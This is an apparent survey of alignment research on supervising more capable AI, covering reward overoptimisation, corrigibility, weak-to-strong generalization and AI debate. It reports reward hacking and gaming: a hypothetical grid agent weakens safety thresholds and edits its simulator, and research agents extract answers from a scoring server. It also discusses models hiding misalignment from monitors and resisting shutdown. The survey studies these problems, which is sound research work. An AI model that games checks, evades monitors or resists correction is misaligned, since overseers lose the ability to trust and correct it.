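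"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports one result that counts against the idea that more capable systems exploit a supervisor more. A model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and quality peaked after the two had drifted almost equally far from their starting points. But the paper compared only two sizes, and it cautions that both models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the trends might break once systems can. METR's August 2026 investigation found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

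They also found that collecting fresh judgements and retraining the reward model is a partial remedy. Under simple assumptions, doing this over *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final gain. The benefit would be much less clear if people could no longer judge the new answers.

### A ceiling on useful optimisation

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much real improvement a given amount of supervision can support. With *M* comparisons between answers, the average gain is at most

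σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the natural spread in the quality of answers, *K* is the drift the developer allows, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a new question. In the most favourable case, where *p* is 1, a thousand comparisons support a gain of up to 3.9σ, and a million up to 5.4σ. Using a thousand times as many comparisons therefore raises the maximum gain by less than 40%.

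Researchers tested the square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern by having a 70-billion-parameter model judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then training much smaller reward models on its judgments. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

The ceiling applies even when the supervisor makes no mistakes, because there are far more possible answers than anyone can compare. A more powerful optimiser can't exceed the ceiling without more information about what people want. The theorem doesn't predict that a system will do worse if it keeps optimising after reaching the ceiling. Its real performance may level off or decline, depending on the errors in the reward model.

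Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied which errors lead to which outcome. They treat the score as true quality plus an error and ask how often the error is extreme. Extreme values are at least exponentially rare in a light-tailed distribution but remain common enough to matter in a heavy-tailed one.

Suppose a certain kind of answer scores 10,000 for no good reason, and the model learns to produce it once in a thousand answers. Its average score rises by 10. If errors are so light-tailed that the original model would have produced such an answer with a probability of e<sup>−10,000</sup>, this change requires a drift of about 10 from the original model, the same as choosing the best of 60,000 answers. If errors are heavy-tailed and the original probability was one in 100 million, the drift is only about 0.01, so the usual penalty for drifting would barely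 increase.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, without becoming any more useful. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality can keep rising as the penalty for moving away from the original model weakens, provided quality has no upper limit. The two open reward models they examined, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, both seemed to be light-tailed.

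That is mildly reassuring about reward models of that generation. But the independence condition probably doesn't hold in practice, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in the real world. A developer can rule out this failure by capping the score. A yes-or-no approval is already capped, but a model can still learn a trick that wins approval every time.

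### Whether the remaining errors are harmless

The calculation with 1,000 actions assumed that every error was fatal. If only a fraction *q* of errors are fatal, the risk is roughly *N*ε*q*, and the limit on ε becomes δ/(*Nq*). If one error in 10,000 were fatal, an ε of 1% would again be good enough. The argument that supervisors must become much more reliable therefore depends on *q* as much as on ε.

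There are reasons to expect a small *q*. Buhl and colleagues thought people might make fewer mistakes about severe harms. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say that most known reward hacking has been benign and that developers can usually fix the reward once they see the problem.

Yudkowsky also accepts that some imperfections are harmless. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he considers an AI that behaves exactly like Paul Christiano but with an IQ five points lower. He would be fairly confident that it wasn't hiding anything dangerous in its work. He wouldn't have that confidence in an AI that people merely couldn't tell apart from a human, because it could have any fault that people can't detect.

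Marklund and colleagues argue that errors stop being harmless once a system is capable enough. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. Its reward increases while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent agent could hardly do this much damage, since nobody would accept its code.

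The main theorem covers an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed score based only on outcomes. To keep such an agent safe, the designer must supply a minimum amount of information about what people want. In the simplest version, this minimum is *D*/*p*, where *p* is the chance that any given outcome is attainable and *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the agent has to be safe half the time, the minimum is about four million bits. Supplying them would take at least four million yes-or-no judgements, which a large company could afford. Marklund and colleagues get an impossible requirement because they count a system's whole future record as one outcome. Describing a single safe outcome might then take terabytes, and the designer would need to describe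 millions or billions of them in case most were unattainable.

The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about the others. A second version groups similar outcomes together, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about another. People, however, generalise across very different situations. For example, they recognise that a blackout is bad whatever caused it. The theorem is strong evidence that a fixed score can become dangerous under extreme optimisation, but weaker evidence that reasonable human judgement can't prevent that danger.

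Marklund and colleagues prove that, for some scores carrying very little information, an agent with limited optimising power does better than one that ignores the score. Such an agent could therefore do useful work under a supervisor whose verdicts would be disastrous if an unrestricted agent optimised for them. But limiting capability also gives up some of what people want from superintelligence, such as a cure for cancer that nobody knows how to find.

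### Errors that no vote removes

Random errors would be easy to remove even if the limit were one error in a million judgements. If 23 reviewers each independently got 10% of judgements wrong, their majority vote would be wrong about once in two million judgements. But if one question in 10,000 misleads all of them, the panel's error rate can't fall below one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, however many reviewers are added.

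A growing capability gap probably changes the mix of errors a supervisor makes. Lapses of attention depend little on how capable the system is, but errors from failing to understand its work become more common as the work gets harder. Yudkowsky argues that human raters' errors follow regular patterns, so a system that learns to predict their approval accurately also learns where they go wrong. In the survey evidence, AI judges also approved far more wrong answers when stronger models had written them.

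A supervisor who knows that a piece of work is too hard to follow can reject it, though this means rejecting some acceptable work too. This approach fails when the work looks simple but is actually too hard to follow, because the supervisor doesn't know to reject it.

Developers might also avoid large gaps by moving in small steps, which should be possible if AI improves as continuously as Barak expects. Earlier systems could then help judge each new one. Yudkowsky expects some gains to be fast enough to break many safety assumptions at once. He compares this with human evolution, in which contraception and other technologies arrived so quickly that natural selection had no time to respond. This is a single case, and AI developers, unlike natural selection, can choose to stop and test during training.

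Barak argues that smooth progress, with no clear threshold, also means nobody will get a quiet period in which to solve the remaining problems. By the time AI is better than people at safety research, he expects it to be deeply embedded in society, including in uses that could do great harm.

### Learning without a second try

Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study crashes. Yudkowsky argues that developers can't train a superintelligence this way, because they can't run a lethal system, see whether it kills them, and then correct it. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. He expects some problems to stay hidden until a system can defeat its developers, because it doesn't face a real choice about whether to try until then.

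In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models fairly well aligned. But he attributes much of the progress to people still being able to read a transcript, see what went wrong and fix it. With a system smarter than they are, they would lose this reliable source of truth. Developers would then have to design a training process they trust even though they can't check the result, which he calls "one-shotting alignment".

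Failures in weaker systems can provide some of the missing experience. Hubinger recommends building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a particular fault so they can test methods of finding and removing it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can tell whether a method works. Yudkowsky accepts that this could help if people foresee the right problems, reproduce them faithfully and find solutions that still work in a far more capable system, but he doubts they will manage all three.

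The misaligned models found so far have been easy to catch. According to Hubinger, they state their bad intentions in their written reasoning or misbehave in made-up scenarios. He suspects that some are acting out the evil AIs of fiction, and that a more capable model might instead behave as it thinks a real misaligned superintelligence would, including by hiding its misalignment better.

Hubinger places some hope in tools that read a model's internal workings. He argues that a more capable model may be better at putting on an act during a test, but that there is no clear reason why it should be better at not thinking about the act. Yudkowsky objects that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Developers could reduce this problem by using some detectors only to check the trained model. But if they used those checks to choose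 between many training methods, they would again favour harder-to-detect bad thoughts to some extent.

### Checking against producing

A supervisor doesn't need to be able to do a task to judge it, and *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) applies this to deception. Christiano thinks it is fairly easy to predict whether a proposed plan would mislead somebody, and easier than devising the plan. If he is right, a supervisor could reliably reject the most dangerous outputs even when the AI is considerably more capable.

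Yudkowsky counters that people usually check whether a system does what they want, while safety also requires that it do nothing they don't want. He calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose an AI writes a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run it and see that the cube is solved, but the program might also use the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals, which a test of the solution would never show.

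In a reply published with the critique, Christiano agreed that the problem is hard. He proposed having a smarter AI oversee the weaker one, with access to its internal workings, and searching separately for situations where the weaker one was likely to behave badly. He saw no reason yet for great pessimism about either approach. Using a smarter overseer removes the capability gap, but it requires a trustworthy AI that is smarter than the one it oversees, and it doesn't show that people can check the work of an AI more capable than they are.

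Yudkowsky goes further and says that if an output is powerful enough to save the world, people can't safely check it before acting on it. He compares a superintelligence's plan to an air conditioner design shown to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

The computer-checked proofs of 2026 are a partial counterexample, because they let people trust important work they can't follow. But a proof doesn't do anything in the world, so its checker never has to predict consequences. The advantage of checking is therefore largest where a complete specification exists, and smallest for plans whose effects depend on how people, markets or living things respond. Many of the plans that could do irreversible harm are of this second kind.

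### A system that wants to be corrected

A supervisor could safely make more mistakes if the system helped to find and repair them. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Christiano uses the word more broadly for a system that also keeps people informed, helps them notice their own mistakes in building it, and leaves them in effective control.

Christiano argues that corrigibility doesn't have to be exact. Even a system with a slightly wrong idea of what its supervisor wants can work out that the supervisor would like that idea to improve. It will therefore accept corrections and try to make any successors it designs more corrigible. Christiano describes a "broad basin of attraction", in which a system that starts close enough moves toward good behaviour. He compares the usual fear to walking along a balance beam, and his own view to walking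 along the bottom of a ravine.

If a system accepts correction only because it shares its supervisor's long-term goals, a small difference in their goals could turn the two into opponents. Christiano prefers a system that acts on what the supervisor wants now, including the wish that it switch off when somebody presses the off button. He expects a smarter system to be better at predicting such wishes, so greater capability should make acting on them easier.

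Corrigibility would reduce *q* in the formula for risk, since many errors that might otherwise become permanent could still be corrected. It wouldn't reduce *q* to zero, because a system fully willing to be corrected could still make an honest mistake that nobody can undo, unless it recognised the danger and asked first.

Yudkowsky calls corrigibility "anti-natural" for a system that reasons about how to achieve its goals. Almost any goal gives such a system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. MIRI's researchers tried and failed to define an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. Yudkowsky compares training a general reasoner to make an exception for correction to training a system on arithmetic and then insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold for familiar problems and break on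 new ones.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares maintained this position in the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints a section of that material in which they argue that "intelligent" usually implies "incorrigible".

Christiano answers that training would shape how the system reasons, rather than give it a rule that it might later reconsider and reject. He concedes that if developers have to train corrigibility into a system, they can't use it as protection against failures of training, because the corrigibility may fail in the same unfamiliar situations as everything else. He would rely mainly on adversarial training, searching for inputs that make the system misbehave and training on them.

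This concession limits how far corrigibility can reduce the need for a reliable supervisor. A corrigible system could tolerate many errors in what its supervisor tells it about ordinary tasks. But the supervisor would still have to judge reliably whether the system is corrigible, and a system that was only pretending would try hardest to deceive the supervisor on that question. Developers would need great accuracy about one property instead of accuracy about everything, which would be a big improvement if the property is as easy to recognise as Christiano believes.

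Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears think the exchange may be worth trying. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms of MIRI said the top priority is stopping the race to superintelligence, but proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal if developers carry on regardless. Harms presents this as a risky plan, as does Wiblin's summary. Hubinger also wants developers to make alignment a stable basin of attraction, with as much margin for error as possible. He thinks training has to achieve this and doesn't assume it will happen naturally.

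### Where facts could settle the dispute

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers can measure how a supervisor's false approvals change as the system grows more capable, as long as they know the right answers. They can test newer reward models for heavy-tailed errors and repeat the model-size comparison with many more than two sizes. They can also train a model to accept correction, continue training it on other tasks, and check whether it still accepts correction. Christiano predicted in 2017 that evidence about corrigibility would arrive long before superintelligence.

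The evidence so far fits both views. Christiano would expect today's models to accept correction most of the time, and so would Yudkowsky, who thinks the trouble starts at higher levels of intelligence. Training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, may provide a more informative test. Hubinger thinks such tasks reward gathering resources and influence, and in early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from such training at 20% to 25%. In late 2025 he still considered it the most worrying possibility and said developers had barely encountered it.

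Other disagreements depend on assumptions that experiments on present systems can't test. Nobody can observe how many aligned superintelligences will exist when a misaligned one appears, or how rare safe outcomes are among everything a superintelligence could cause. The acceptable level of risk is a choice, and changing it from one in a thousand to one in two loosens the limit on ε by a factor of about 700.

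Some of the apparent conflict disappears once people say which systems they mean. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* considers the fear that training gives AI strange drives that lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems. Its author takes this fear seriously but worries less than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially about systems of intermediate capability that could help with safety research. Someone can consistently believe that a fallible supervisor is good enough for those systems but not nearly good enough for a superintelligence.

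## Training a system to outgrow its supervisor's errors

An AI system can become more accurate than the supervisor that trained it. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model trains on a weaker model's flawed labels and makes fewer mistakes than those labels contain. If the effect were strong enough, people could train a superhuman system using judgements much less reliable than the system has to be.

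Burns and colleagues introduced an experiment in 2023 that tests this without a superhuman system. A small model, the teacher, plays the part of the human supervisor, and a large model, the student, plays the superhuman system. The experiment has five steps:

1. Train the teacher on questions with true answers.
2. Let the teacher answer new questions. Its answers, some of them wrong, become the labels.
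3. Train the student on those labels.
4. Train a second copy of the large model on the true answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best the large model could be expected to do.
5. Test all three models on questions that none of them has seen.

The result is usually given as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. In one test, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, to label photographs for training two newer models. The first model reached 60.7% accuracy, compared with 56.6% for AlexNet and 63.7% for the same model trained on correct labels. Its PGR was therefore (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6), or about 58%.

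| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The second student was more accurate but had a lower PGR, because its ceiling was much higher. PGR measures how much of a model's potential the training brings out, not the system error rate, which was still 36% for the second student.

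### Results by type of task

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but the size of the improvement varied widely.

| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
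| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% when the gap was small |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

With the same teacher, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language questions but less on chess. Some chess students did worse than the same model with no extra training, so training on weak labels had hidden ability the model already had.

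The third task had the worst results, and it matters most for supervision because it is the reward model's job in RLHF. Burns and colleagues raised PGR on this task to between 30% and 40%. They first trained the student to write the chatbot conversations, then stopped the main training at the best moment, which they needed the true answers to find.

Their most successful method encourages the student to trust itself. Ordinary training pulls the student toward the teacher's label. The confidence method pulls it toward a mixture:

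target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own firm answer

Suppose the teacher gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, the student leans toward false, and α is 0.75. The target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.2, so training now pushes the student toward "false". The value of α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student has time to learn from the teacher what the task is.

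This raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small, and none of the methods worked on all three kinds of task. The method also relied on knowing that half the statements in each set were true. A developer trying to identify an AI's dangerous actions wouldn't know in advance what proportion of them are dangerous.

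### Why a student can beat its teacher

Random errors are hard to imitate. If a teacher mislabels one film review in five at random, no rule predicts which ones, and the simplest pattern that fits the labels is the difference between positive and negative reviews. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) formalizes a related idea. A student can correct a wrong label if the example has many close neighbours with right labels, and in the same way it can learn to handle examples the teacher never labelled.

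The student may also already have the right concept. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked, so the teacher only has to indicate that this is the concept to use. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for a simple model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and get the hard ones from its own pretraining.

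*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, under idealised conditions, the improvement is at least as large as the student's remaining disagreement with the labels:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

If the teacher's average squared error is 0.20 and the trained student still differs from the teacher's labels by 0.05 on the same measure, the student's error is at most 0.15. The student does better than the teacher at the real task because it fails to fit some of the teacher's labels. The theorem requires that the student can represent the true answers exactly, so that whatever it fails to fit is the teacher's error.

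Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, extend this to several teachers. In their model, the student inherits all of the part of a teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. They give an example in which the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A less accurate supervisor may therefore be a better choice than the most accurate one if its mistakes are of a kind the student can't learn.

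Experiments with language models fit this account fairly well. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 12 pairs of models trained on 15 tasks. Average accuracy was 79.2% for the teachers, 82.5% for the students and 86.3% for the ceiling models, a PGR of about 46%. When the teacher was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, which must have come from its own knowledge. The student also learned some new things from the teacher, since it was right in 42.2% of cases where the teacher was right and the ceiling model was wrong.

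Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes had differed from the teacher's before training. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues allowed for the difference in accuracy between the two models. They also compared 130 language models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, replacing human supervisors with AI ones could reduce how much students gain.

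### When the student copies the errors

Burns and colleagues tested whether the type of error matters by giving students sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different mistakes. The students became far more accurate than the labels when the mistakes were random. When the mistakes came from a teacher that used a subset of the students' own features, the students could reproduce them and barely improved.

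An extreme version of the experiment added a sentence to every question giving the teacher's answer. The student could then match the labels just by reading them, and average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence method, it was about 5%, compared with about 80% on the original questions.

Students can also learn a teacher's mistakes gradually. When the gap between student and teacher was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through all the labels once. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found the same pattern in a mathematical model of image recognition: the student corrects wrong labels early but can get worse if training continues.

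In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) work out how much stopping training early can help in a simple network. On a scale where a model that has learned nothing has an error of 1, the student's error can't fall below the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.1 can at best produce a student with an error of 0.01. If training never stops, the student ends up reproducing the teacher, including its mistakes.

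Limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as stopping early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a student can beat its teacher even if it is no more capable and trains until it fits every label. In many of the cases the paper analyses, this happens only for an intermediate number of labels, because the student doesn't learn the task with too few and learns the teacher's errors as well with too many. The paper cites a large study of language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

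So more supervision of the same quality can make a system worse, which doesn't happen with true labels. The developer has to stop training at the right point, and the weak labels are a poor guide to where that is. On language questions, using the true answers to decide when to stop gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than using the teacher's answers.

Systematic errors that follow a simple rule are the most likely to persist after training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives the example of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. If people consistently reward flattery, learning to flatter is an easy way for a model to fit their judgements. The proposed remedy is to give the model a description of the evaluator, including its weaknesses, during training, and to replace it with a description of an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. This can only correct for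 weaknesses that the developer can describe.

Li and Cai prove that a developer can't always tell from the teachers' labels whether a student will improve on its teacher. They construct two situations in which the questions, the teachers' answers and the trained students are identical, but the true answers differ. Training on the first teacher's labels therefore gives a student that is better than that teacher in one situation and worse in the other. As with Moya and colleagues' audits of automatic checkers, the missing information has to come from another source. But Li and Cai find that a small number of true labels can be enough, since the developer only needs to resolve the few points that affect the decision.

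*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a more practical use of true labels. Its method trains a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether the teacher's label is correct. The student then trains only on the labels most likely to be correct. This small network learns from questions with known answers, so it may be less dependable on questions harder than any of those.

### Improving the teacher

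If a student inherits some of its teacher's errors, giving it a better teacher should help. Sang and colleagues tested this for the first phase of their two-phase roadmap, using true-or-false judgements about answers to school science questions. They trained 17 copies of GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, on different random samples of the questions. They pooled the copies' judgements and used them as labels to train three larger versions of GPT-2.

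| Model | One teacher | Pooled teachers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: GPT-2-small | 66.1% | 68.9% | +2.8 |
| Student: GPT-2-medium | 65.9% | 67.8% | +1.9 |
| Student: GPT-2-large | 67.6% | 68.8% | +1.2 |
| Student: GPT-2-XL | 68.2% | 68.2% | 0 |

Larger students gained less from better supervision. Sang and colleagues suggest that the gap between student and teacher had become too wide for the teacher to supervise effectively. If this pattern is general, making a supervisor more reliable helps less as AI becomes more capable relative to it, and supervisors would have to improve faster and faster to have the same effect.

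These results are weak evidence for such a pattern. The test set had 2,000 items, so chance could easily move a score by a percentage point. In a second experiment, which trained teachers one after another to fix their predecessors' mistakes, the single GPT-2-small teacher started at 68.5% instead of 66.1%. The difference between these two starting scores is almost as large as the whole gain from pooling. When Sang and colleagues pooled GPT-2-medium teachers, the XL student did improve, from 73.0% to 73.8%.

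The gains may also shrink because pooling removes random errors, which a strong student would have outgrown anyway. After pooling, none of the three students in the table was more accurate than its teachers.

The other experiments used Qwen models, with a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher standing in for the human supervisor. In the human–AI interaction experiment, a 7-billion-parameter assistant gave the teacher background knowledge about each question before the teacher judged the answer. The teacher's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9%, and the student's from 82.6% to 84.8%. Combining the verdicts of 11 such runs raised the teacher's accuracy to 76.8% and the student's to 85.1%. Better supervision still helped even though the student started 15 points ahead of its teacher, a far wider gap in accuracy than between the GPT-2 models.

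The assistant was the same base model as the student, so the student's own knowledge helped write its labels. This is useful if the model is honest, but a deceptive model could influence its own training through those labels.

Debate didn't help when two assistants argued for and against each answer and the small model judged. The small model's accuracy was 67.6% alone, 64.2% after one round of debate and 66.7% after three. The student's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.2%. In one case the small model correctly judged that organic chemistry isn't the study of hydrogen, but reversed its answer after reading the arguments. Sang and colleagues blame the limited abilities of the models, which had no training in debate, and think debate may be poorly suited to factual questions.

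Together, the experiments support the claim that better labels usually make a somewhat better student. But they used only one set of questions, the models were small even for 2024, and the largest GPT-2 is only about twelve times the size of the smallest. Burns and colleagues studied a much larger range and found that wider size gaps helped on language questions but hurt on chess. The gap could plausibly matter more than these experiments show, but its effect seems to depend on the task.

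### AI agents that look for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, the goal of raising the PGR of a 4-billion-parameter student supervised by a half-billion-parameter teacher. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague direction and worked in its own sandbox, but the agents shared their findings and code. They couldn't see the true answers, but they could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

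Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose weak labels best match how the student already groups similar cases. This resembles the theory about neighbours with right labels.

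The best method also worked on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives its PGR as 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, accuracy rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They think the model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, possibly because they asked for those preferences too simply. They tried only one method, so the result doesn't show that the approach fails at that scale.

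The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted true answers from the server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They were able to catch and disqualify such entries because they understood the task and had the answers.

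The experiment is impressive as automated research, and it shows that small models can reach much higher PGRs than they did in 2023. But the whole search depended on a score calculated from true answers. Anthropic hopes that methods found on checkable problems will carry over to problems where no such score exists. The agents' best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger in Anthropic's later work on correcting known faults, but those faults were also checkable.

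### Would it work with human supervisors?

Human errors may be much easier to copy than a small model's. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a superhuman system will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, even when the person is wrong. In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, but nobody had trained them to imitate small models. The test that put the teacher's opinion in the question may be closer to the real situation, and almost all of the benefit disappeared in that test.

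The right answers may also be harder to elicit. GPT-4 had read human discussions of most of the subjects in its tests, but no text contains the answers to questions that people have never solved. The AlexNet experiment eases this worry a little, because its students had never seen a labelled photograph and still recovered about half the gap.

Another difference is that developers of a superhuman system won't be able to calculate a PGR, because finding the ceiling and measuring the student's accuracy both require true labels. If the student starts to disagree more with its human supervisors, it may have outgrown their mistakes or learned something else entirely. Burns and colleagues suggest checking the analogy by having eight-year-olds supervise today's strongest models, which would at least test supervision that contains human errors while adults still know the answers.

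Finally, they assume the strong model isn't working against its developers. A model pursuing its own goals could learn exactly what its supervisors meant and still not act on it.

### What it does to the required reliability

For a bounded superhuman system, weak-to-strong generalization could make a less reliable supervisor good enough. Suppose people misjudge 20% of cases and the system would misjudge 5% if it were trained on true labels. With a PGR of 80%, the trained system misjudges 20 − 0.8 × 15, or 8%. Without weak-to-strong generalization, the supervisors would need an error rate of 8% themselves to get the same result. In a low-stakes setting, an 8% error rate might be acceptable, and people could still establish enough true answers to check that the training had helped. The method raises the tolerable rate only for supervisor errors that the system doesn't learn, so it hardly changes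 the tolerable rate for a simple misconception that all the supervisors share.

The requirement is much stricter for a superintelligence that must make no more than one error in a million. Even if its ceiling were perfect, training it with supervisors who were wrong 10% of the time would require a PGR of 99.999%. Oliveira and Paquette's limit applies to squared error, which isn't the same as a share of wrong judgements. If the limit carried over, the supervisor could make no more than one error in a thousand, even if training stopped at exactly the right time.

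Burns and colleagues propose using the method to train a moderately superhuman model, rather than applying it directly to a superintelligence. They assume that this model could do the remaining alignment research, and that weak supervision would have to bridge a gap of perhaps four orders of magnitude in computing power to train it.

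## Debate and other ways to tolerate flawed judgement

Debate makes the supervisor's task easier, whereas weak-to-strong generalization leaves the task as hard as it was and relies on the system to generalize correctly despite the supervisor's mistakes. In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue over an answer, and the judge only has to settle the last small point on which they disagree. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, and the safety case for a slightly superhuman research system relies on it.

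### From a large question to a small one

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that has written a long, complicated change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the AI defends the function by tracing through it. The opponent then attacks a single step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent answers that the company runs a different version. A person can look up which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the change.

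Narrowing a question this way takes few rounds. Suppose one debater claims that all million steps of a computation are correct. The opponent says which half contains an error, then which half of that half, and after 20 rounds the judge has only one step to check. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in principle, such a debate can let a judge with little computing power settle far harder problems than it could solve alone.

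Debate might work even when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. A more capable system is better at deceiving the judge, but its opponent is also better at exposing the deception, and the judge has to be reliable only about the small questions left at the end of the debate. This reasoning assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. The 2018 proof also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

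### A flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater breaks an easy question into pieces so hard that its opponent can't tell which one is wrong, even though it knows one must be.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob has to guess which range does. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten more, and they repeat the process. After six rounds, Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of having guessed right every time. The judge almost always ends up looking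 at a small claim that is true, and rules for Alice.

Arguments of this kind arose without prompting in Barnes's experiments, so training might well teach debaters to use them. A method from 2024 avoids the problem by making the debater write out its whole argument in a form that people could check. But this gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

### Estimating instead of finding

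Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, no longer requires Bob to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim in the same way. A person judges the final subclaim. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, as shown by his estimates in the next round or, at the end, by the person's judgement.

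Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument almost none. If Alice picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. It is true nine times in ten, so on average she gains nothing, and an obfuscated argument no longer helps her.

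Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy a dishonest Alice might use, Bob has one that limits her average gains and needs only moderately more computing power than hers. The computing power Bob needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original theorem caused by the researchers' definition of stability.

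Stability is the price of the method. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability *h* of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with a probability of at most ρ*h*, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. (This ρ has nothing to do with the loss per decision in Christiano's low-stakes setting.)

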